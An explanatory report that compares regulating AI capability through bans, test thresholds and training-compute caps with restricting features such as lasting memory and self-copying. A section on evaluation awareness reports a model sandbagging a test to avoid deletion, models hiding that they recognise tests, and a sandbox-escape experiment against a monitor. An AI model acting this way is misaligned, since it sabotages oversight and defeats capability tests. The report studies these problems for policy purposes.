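# Regulating how capable AI is, or regulating design features such as memory and replication

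## What a rule on AI can aim at

Many of the laws, standards and company policies that govern artificial intelligence (AI) cover particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Some cover the technology itself, whatever people use it for, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed two kinds of rule for this purpose. One keeps AI systems below a certain level of ability. The other restricts how people build and run the systems, regardless of their ability. For instance, it might restrict whether a system may carry memories from one session to the next or start copies of itself. People who favour restrictions on memory and copying argue that these would be easier to enforce than limits on ability.

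Rules on a technology cover its harmless uses as well as its harmful ones, so they need a stronger justification than rules on a single use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives catastrophic or irreversible damage as that justification, because a remedy after the event may be inadequate. It also warns that careless rules on a technology can burden benign uses and create loopholes.

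### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a specification of how to combine them with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Developers usually don't change the weights after release. The weights are stored in a file, so they are easy to copy.

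Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about what a thousand of those chips could do in a year.

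Answering one request with a trained model takes far less computing than training it did. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and a company can run as many instances of the same weights as it has chips for. Popular services need so many instances that most AI computing now goes into running models rather than training them (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

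A bare model only turns an input into an output. It cannot open a web page or look up what a user asked yesterday without a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, stored notes and the ability to act in steps. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal over many steps, acting on its surroundings.

The EU's AI Act places different duties on providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, so the boundary between the two matters legally. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for a usable boundary, then proposed their own. They define a model as the trained weights plus the exact specification needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts.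 A small add-on set of trained weights is therefore part of the model, but the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation and a database from which the system fetches documents are not. Agents, with their memory stores and tools, count as systems.

### Capability limits and feature limits

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it, so it varies with the effort they put in. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which performance depended only partly on the model's weights. A small open model from the Qwen family matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, once researchers let it use more computing on each answer and combine its own attempts. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser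 and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a software flaw previously unknown to the software's makers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues observe that developers now ask less often what a model can do, and more often what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

A capability limit, which some writers call capability suppression, is a rule meant to keep AI systems below a level of ability, however they are built. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill containing a very broad limit in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Nothing in the definition concerns memory,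 copying or network design. A capability limit can also cover a single field. Under the same bill, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of particular dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

An architectural feature is a property of how a system is built or run, such as lasting memory, that one can describe without saying how well the system performs. A feature limit forbids or restricts such a property. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose several, including "no autonomous cloud acquisition" and "no unsupervised self-deployment", to prevent AI whose copies could vary, pass on changes and evolve. An inspector could check whether an agent can rent servers on its own, and would not need to know how good it is at chemistry.

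Some proposals, such as rules on "precursors" to superintelligence, may limit capabilities, design features or both. The Sanders–Casar bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the first on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. That is a capability, so checking for it means measuring performance.

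### Where a feature can sit

Engineers mostly use "architecture" to mean the design of the neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and which operations they perform. Sun and colleagues quote an older, broader definition from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent consists of a program and an architecture, and the architecture comprises the sensors, the actuators (the parts that act on the world) and the computing device. For feature limits, architectural features are broader still and can be part of the model, the scaffold, or the permissions and machines that the system runs on.

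Memory, for example, can be part of the model or part of the scaffold. It is part of the model if the weights keep changing with experience after release, which is called continual learning. Goemans and colleagues note that today's language models mostly don't use continual learning, because training a network on new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones. Memory can also be a folder of notes that the scaffold loads at the start of each session. In that case the weights never change, so examining the model would not reveal the memory.

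Copying depends even less on the network. *From Text to Life* (2024) defines system-level self-replication as a process in which a system copies itself or its components, and describes agents that start "siblings" to share a task as an early form. An agent that reaches its model through a hosted service can start siblings without access to the weights file. It needs a password, a budget and an operator who has not switched the option off. To copy the whole system to new machines, the agent would also need the weights or continued access to the service that holds them.

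Who could comply with a rule on a feature also depends on which part of the system contains it. The developer controls the weights, but another firm may have written the scaffold, and a cloud company may own the machines. A law against persistent memory (information that outlasts a session and changes how the system behaves later) would not cover the notes folder if it applied only to models.

### One model, three products

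Suppose a company trains one model and sells three products that run on it. The chat service answers questions and discards everything when the user closes the window. The assistant has a scaffold that writes notes after every session about the user's projects and which approaches failed, and keeps them for months. The agent takes on long jobs and deletes its notes when each job ends, but the company has given it a cloud account that lets it start more instances of itself partway through a job without anyone's approval.

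| Product | Weights | Test of the model's capability | Keeps information between sessions | Starts copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | same | same result | no | no |
| Assistant | same | same result | yes | no |
| Agent | same | same result | no | yes |

A rule on the model's capability would treat the chat service, the assistant and the agent the same way, because all three use the same model, which is either below the limit or not. Under rules on features, a regulator could allow the chat service, attach conditions to the assistant and forbid the agent from starting copies, without assessing how capable the model is.

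The contrast is weaker if the regulator tests finished products instead of the bare model. Months of notes may help with months-long work, and ten instances in parallel may solve a problem that one cannot, so the three products could well get different scores. *Beyond Training* (2026) groups together several recent proposals that tend toward this approach, judging a deployed system by its "capability profile" more than by the computing used to train it. But a score would not show whether memory, copying or a better search tool had produced it.

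Feature limits have the opposite gap, because they don't depend on how capable the model is. A rule against lasting memory would still apply to the assistant if it ran on a much weaker model that could barely keep a calendar, and would still not apply to the chat service if it ran on a far stronger one.

### The question and the answers on offer

Should lawmakers limit how capable AI systems are, or limit features such as memory and replication, and which kind of limit could they enforce? Sanders and Casar would ban systems above a level of ability and pause advanced development until a regulator exists. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about evolvable AI, meaning systems that can reproduce and inherit changes. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) defends precaution against a critic who accepts the danger but thinks they overstate how close it is. Heim and Koessler would use training compute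 to identify which models deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to decide what their developers must do. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules on models and add others for systems, agents, companies and cloud providers. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock would delay any strict rules while governments spend heavily on the expertise and legal powers to regulate later. They also reject the view that existing law and voluntary standards are enough.

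### Five tests for a regulatory target

Each of these proposals, except leaving matters to existing law, eventually requires a target, such as a test score, an amount of computing, or a type of memory. A good target is one that lawmakers can define and inspectors can observe. It is also hard to evade and tied to the harm, and restricting it sacrifices little benefit.

A rule on AI must first define what it covers, because a court has to apply its words. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists requirements for legal definitions, derived from EU and US law. A definition must be precise and understandable, must cover neither too much nor too little, and should be practicable and flexible. Sun and colleagues add that a non-specialist should be able to decide from the text alone whether something falls under it. They also repeat the common advice that laws should describe what a technology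 does, not how it works, since methods go out of date. This advice is hard to reconcile with limits on design features, which can follow it only if they describe the feature by its function. For example, a limit on "information that outlasts a session" would still apply if storage methods changed, unlike a limit on "a vector database", which is one current storage technique.

What regulators can observe depends on timing as much as on access. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, so governments have instead used training compute as a proxy for capability, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, since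 testers who don't find the ability may simply have tested poorly.

A rule is hard to evade when evading it means giving up the thing one wanted. Heim and Koessler argue that this is true of rules on training compute, because a developer who uses less compute with a given method gets a weaker model. Rules based on test scores lack this protection, because a company can choose convenient tests or build a model that underperforms on them but keeps its skills. Limits on features can also be evaded. For example, if a chat service keeps no memory between conversations, a user can clumsily recreate it by saving each conversation and pasting it into the next.

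What a rule targets is usually linked to harm through several steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these three connections is perfect. The connection between capability and risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can respond. The steps are different for a design feature, and someone has to spell them out. For memory, that means explaining what harm becomes possible when an assistant remembers and how often that harm would follow.

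A rule can pass every other test and still fail on benefit. Heim and Koessler include the related property that training compute rises with a developer's spending, so a threshold spares small firms. That property concerns who pays for compliance, but judging a ban also requires counting what users lose. Customers of the assistant may be paying for the same notes that a rule on memory would remove.

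Heim and Koessler published a first-pass rating of eleven possible targets against criteria close to the first four of these. Training compute scored high on ease of measurement and resistance to evasion, and medium on its link to risk. Capability tests scored better than compute on risk and worse on evasion. "Model architecture and training algorithm" scored low on risk and ease of measurement, but this category referred to the network's internal design, such as its number of layers. Lasting memory and self-copying were not on the list, so the low scores don't directly apply to limits on those features. Heim and Koessler also rated targets mainly for use as a first filter, which brings a model to a regulator's attention and whose errors do fairly little harm. In their view, cruder proxies should carry lighter and less final requirements, so a target good enough to trigger a report may still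 be too crude to support a ban.

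## Limits on capability: bans, tests and caps on computing power

Capability limits take three main forms. A legislature can describe a level of ability in words and ban any system that reaches it. A regulator or company can run tests and impose conditions on models that score too high. Governments can also cap the computing used in training, on the theory that less computing produces a weaker model. Proposals often combine these forms, because a ban in words has little effect until someone decides how to measure whether a system has reached the banned level.

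### Bans defined by ability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw two kinds of AI system. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the first kind can "match or exceed" human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or could do so after an easy modification. The second kind could plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Reason magazine notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer might commit a crime without intending to.

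Journalists who covered the bill's launch described a higher threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the ban covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds". Roll Call explains that superintelligence usually refers to AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. If a system only has to match people to be banned, the ban covers AGI too.

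OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his plan for the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he is right, Astra would arguably be illegal under "match or exceed" but not under "exceed" alone.

Even if the verb's meaning were settled, a court would have to decide which humans to compare the model with. Astra does better than an average adult in many fields, but a comparison with the best specialist in each field would give a more mixed result. Prosecution and defence could both cite the security company Irregular's tests of the model's hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it a perfect average score on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, and reports no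 successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The court would also need to know how many fields make a "broad range", and how much work counts as an "easy" modification. For example, a developer can switch off its model's safeguards with very little effort, while building a better scaffold might take a team several months and can raise performance a good deal.

The second half of the definition is even harder to test, because testers cannot have a system try to overthrow a government. They would have to measure component skills, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and then judge whether a system with all of them could succeed.

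Other proposals define superintelligence differently. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". That wording would exempt a system with a single lasting cognitive weakness. The definition in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal combines superhuman cognitive performance with the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket.

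A ban with a low capability threshold would cover products that many people already use, while one with a high threshold would cover nothing until somebody had built the dangerous system. Sanders and Casar try to avoid this problem by adding earlier checks to the ban. Their bill would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, Roll Call reports, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The bill would also ban a list of precursor traits. The department would therefore need a way to judge, from a plan or a partly trained model, how capable the finished system would be.

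### Thresholds set by test results

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. A company describes a dangerous level of ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches it.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls its top level of hacking ability "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". While a later model, Astra, was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it later concluded that Astra had reached it.

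OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same rating. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* quotes OpenAI as saying that the designation "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". A threshold of this kind allows the ability but sets conditions on it. A regulator could use the same test to ban models with that ability, but would then rely much more heavily on the test being right.

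### Why a failed test proves little

A model that fails a task may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, so a test result is only a lower bound on capability. Further testing can raise that bound but cannot establish an upper bound.

Chance can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that succeeds in 22% of its attempts at an attack would still fail twelve times in a row in about one of every twenty such tests, so twelve straight failures can't rule out a success rate that high with the usual 95% confidence. An attacker with such a model could keep trying until an attack worked. The calculation also assumes that attackers would use the same setup as the testers, but they might find a better one.

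On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network built by AISI. Unlike an earlier, easier network, it had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete,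 wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

The test conditions favoured the models in some respects. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Testing without safeguards makes sense for a capability threshold, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too. But the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

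A reader of Irregular's report alone might have put GPT-6 Astra below a threshold defined by attacks on hardened targets. AISI's findings don't contradict Irregular's, because AISI used different targets. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, while on AISI's network they scored 100% and 0%. A regulator setting a legal threshold could therefore treat the two models as near equals or as different classes of system, depending on which test it adopted.

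Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models pass every time. Both Astra models now score 100% on Zero Energy and differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's previous milestone, the first success by any model on a small and weakly defended network, dates from April 2026. A regulator that relied on such tests would have to build harder ones every few months, and Zero Energy took five months to build.

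### When a model suspects a test

Capability tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model that did both could score below a capability limit while keeping the forbidden skill.

In at least one reported case, a model worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the case.

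AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. AISI summarised its findings on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer).

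The 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hid any skills, because an alignment evaluation measures how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. A model can also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal workings to measure something closer to acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

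Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has some evidence on how awareness of being tested skews results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by its chief executive, summarises the work. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and fell when they added awareness. This awareness thus seems to make models behave better. If the same tendency carried over to tests of dangerous skills, where a low score looks safe, the tests would understate capability. It is plausible that the tendency carries over, but there is much less evidence for this.

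Refusals can distort a test score without any deception. In one AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without alerting a monitoring program. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs. AISI excluded those runs, and in the weakest sandbox the model succeeded in 45% of the rest. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. Assuming the model refused equally often in every sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered its score to about 16% and hidden most of the improvement.

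Testers can check for sandbagging by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is getting less reliable. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no visible reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model.

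Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, or access to the model's internals, so that they can detect when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, and steer the model during the test. Testers who have the model's weights can also train it briefly on the task itself, which tends to bring out skills that prompting alone misses. These methods raise the lower bound that testing can set on a model's capability, but they require developers to give regulators far more access than a questionnaire or a test through the developer's public service would.

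### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute avoids most of these problems, because it applies before there is a model to test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a detailed version for MIRI in November 2025. Their treaty would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition and sort training runs by size:

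- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

The upper threshold is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high could be disastrous.

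To verify compliance, intelligence and police agencies would first find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would then move those chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory so that nobody could divert them. There, inspectors would check what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. The coalition would impose export controls and sanctions on countries outside the agreement and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

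The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would use a compute threshold to decide which AI systems enter a testing programme. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition through a rule that Congress approves. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The MIRI draft is stricter and would forbid crossing a threshold a hundred times lower.

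For scale, an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 10²² operations in a year.

| Training compute | A100 chips needed for a one-year run | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Scher and colleagues: ban above this |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: "advanced" system |

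Real training runs often reach only about half of a chip's full speed, which would double these numbers. Newer chips are several times faster than the A100, which would reduce the numbers.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI systems improve through more computing power and through better methods, such as a more efficient network design or cleaner training data. Governments can control computing power far more easily than methods. Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the main reasons in their work on compute governance: AI chips can be detected, counted and withheld, and their supply chain is concentrated.

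Large clusters are hard to hide. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips draw about four megawatts before cooling, which shows up in electricity records, and clusters of that size are often visible on satellite images. A few factories make almost all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A government can therefore learn where most new chips go if a handful of firms cooperate.

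Training compute also has a natural unit, the operation. As a rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per model parameter (weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which would fall in the monitored band of the MIRI draft. An inspector can check this figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

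Chips are also rival goods, meaning that two developers cannot use the same chip at once. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. A training method has none of these properties. It may fit in a few pages or in an employee's memory, and a researcher who shares it with a colleague still has it. No one can meaningfully count the ideas a laboratory holds, or take one back after publication.

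Lower caps on computing power are harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but the ban they propose starts at about a hundred A100s running for a year. Those chips would draw around 40 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, so electricity records would be of little help in finding them. Enforcing the ban at that scale depends on having already accounted for nearly every chip.

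Limits on training compute also don't stop someone from copying the weights of a finished model and using it without repeating the training run.

### How a cap erodes

Under a fixed cap on compute, AI systems can still become more capable as training methods improve. Researchers describe this with "effective compute", which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a chosen starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a run at cap *C* after *t* years has an effective compute of *C* × *gᵗ*.

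Suppose the cap on training stays at 10²⁴ operations while training efficiency triples each year. After one year, a developer who obeys the cap can train a model about as good as one that would originally have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations. After two years the equivalent is 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and after three it is 2.7 × 10²⁵, or 27 times the cap.

A tripling of efficiency each year is close to the standard estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a margin of error of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year.

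Later work suggests that a low cap might stay effective for longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources of these gains. The improvements the researchers tested or found in other studies accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over roughly the same period, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A strict cap would keep all new models fairly small. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

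However, both studies cover methods only up to 2023, before AI did much of the research. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on clearly specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate is about performance, which may have improved partly because of more computing power, so it does not translate directly into training efficiency. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, they would amount to two triplings, or a ninefold increase, each year.

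| Yearly efficiency gain | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Years until it is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 |
| 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 |

The last column shows how long it would be before a run at MIRI's limit could match what a run at the Hawley–Blumenthal line could achieve at the start. That time ranges from about two years to more than eleven, so the value of a fixed cap depends heavily on a rate that researchers know only roughly. The middle rows seem the most reasonable guide for a cap without limits on research. The bottom row isn't far-fetched, because current AI models would still be available to help with that research.

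### Distillation and computing at run time

Developers can also get around a cap by using existing models. In distillation, they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher has already done the learning that takes the most computing power, so the student only has to imitate the results. In January 2025 DeepSeek released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the help of its large R1 model. These smaller models reasoned far better than their size would have suggested.

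The computing involved can be very small. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require monitoring. However, DeepSeek's smaller models began as existing open models, some of which had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. A cap could cover this case if its text counted the computing used to train the starting weights, and perhaps the teacher, as part of the new run. Inspectors would then need to know where every set of weights came from, which they could not learn by counting chips.

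Computing power used at run time is another gap. A trained model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The user must still be able to recognise the right answer, which is easy when it is a computer program that either runs or crashes but hard when it is a business plan. The small Qwen model that Goemans and colleagues describe matched OpenAI's o3-mini this way, with no additional training.

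A limit on training compute does not restrict any of this. The monitoring in the MIRI draft would distinguish training a model from running one, mainly so that people could keep running the models they have. Some proposals go further, including one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in which the tiers of regulation also depend on how fast a system computes while running. Such limits affect far more people, since every user of an AI service uses run-time computing and few train a model.

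The boundary between training a model and running it is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common training method for reasoning models, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers and then adjusts its weights according to which ones succeeded. Much of this work is running the model, so an inspector who saw only that part might mistake a training run for an ordinary service.

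### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Supporters of compute caps know that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition could change its thresholds after the agreement took effect. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also allows changes, but they would be slow because they require both a federal rule and a vote in Congress. If efficiency triples every year, a one-year delay would let developers do under the cap what took three times as much computing power a year earlier.

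Keeping effective compute constant would require lowering the cap steeply. With efficiency tripling each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. After a little over four years it would reach 10²², roughly what one A100 chip can perform in a year. A rule that began with large data centres would by then cover the equipment of university departments, small companies and some hobbyists. Each reduction would also make violations harder to detect, because smaller clusters are easier to hide.

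To slow this erosion, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training algorithms, as well as research that would make their agreement harder to verify. If the ban cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a factor of three to 1.5, it would take more than eleven years, rather than about four, for a training run of 10²⁴ operations to achieve what now takes 10²⁶. That would make a cap with research limits much stronger than a cap alone.

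The research ban would also be hard to monitor. Limits on compute are attractive because governments can track chips, but research has no equivalent, so they would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. They would also have to decide which research the ban covers. A method that makes training cheaper could help a hospital build a better diagnostic model and help someone else evade the cap, and the two uses may involve identical code.

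Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI capabilities and the US lead in the technology, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also see some danger that governments could abuse it for authoritarian ends, though they think the present course is more dangerous in that respect. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable. Many people who put the risk much lower would not accept them.

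A country could try the same measures alone and avoid the difficulties of a treaty, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They thought their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that further advances in capability or in development methods could weaken it.

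## The argument for restricting features instead

A test can miss a skill that a model has, and a cap on computing power loses force as training methods improve. Both problems come from trying to control ability. Several researchers would instead restrict what allows an AI system to last and spread, however able it is. The case for doing so has five premises, and different writers defend different ones:

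1. Some of the worst outcomes require AI that persists and copies itself, and intelligence alone would not bring them about.
2. Lawmakers can define persistence and copying without measuring intelligence.
3. Inspectors can observe them.
4. Most of the benefits of AI survive without them.
5. People cannot easily add them back to a capable system that lacks them.

The first premise concerns whether such a rule would be worth having. The other four concern whether it would work at an acceptable price.

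### Evolution without superior intelligence

The first premise comes from biology. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* presents an extreme version, in which computers cannot threaten humanity's existence unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. The argument for feature limits needs only the weaker claim that some disasters depend on replication.

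*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, defends that claim at length. Two of its authors, Müller and Szathmáry, are evolutionary biologists, and the third, Steels, is an AI researcher. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires that copies inherit features from their predecessors, that they differ from one another, and that some spread more than others.

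They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which variants count as successful and control which ones reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Developers already work this way. Promptbreeder, for example, generates many versions of the instructions given to a model, tests them, and builds new versions from the best. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the goal. Variants that copy themselves quickly, take resources from others or evade controls become common because those traits help them spread.

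Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, is an early example of the second scenario. Ray filled it with small self-copying programs that competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' summary of the PNAS paper, parasites soon evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. These programs had nothing like human intelligence. However, Ray built Tierra to make copying easy. It is therefore evidence about what follows once programs replicate freely, not about how likely modern AI is to reach that point.

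Organisms can also cause harm without superior intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses this example to argue that evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. AI systems and people draw on some of the same resources, so a system that replicated efficiently would eventually divert some that people need to survive. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots with the intelligence of an animal could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated.

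AI could also evolve faster than living things, which mostly depend on random mutations. An AI agent could pass on what it had learned. It could also identify a function it lacked and look for code that provides it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

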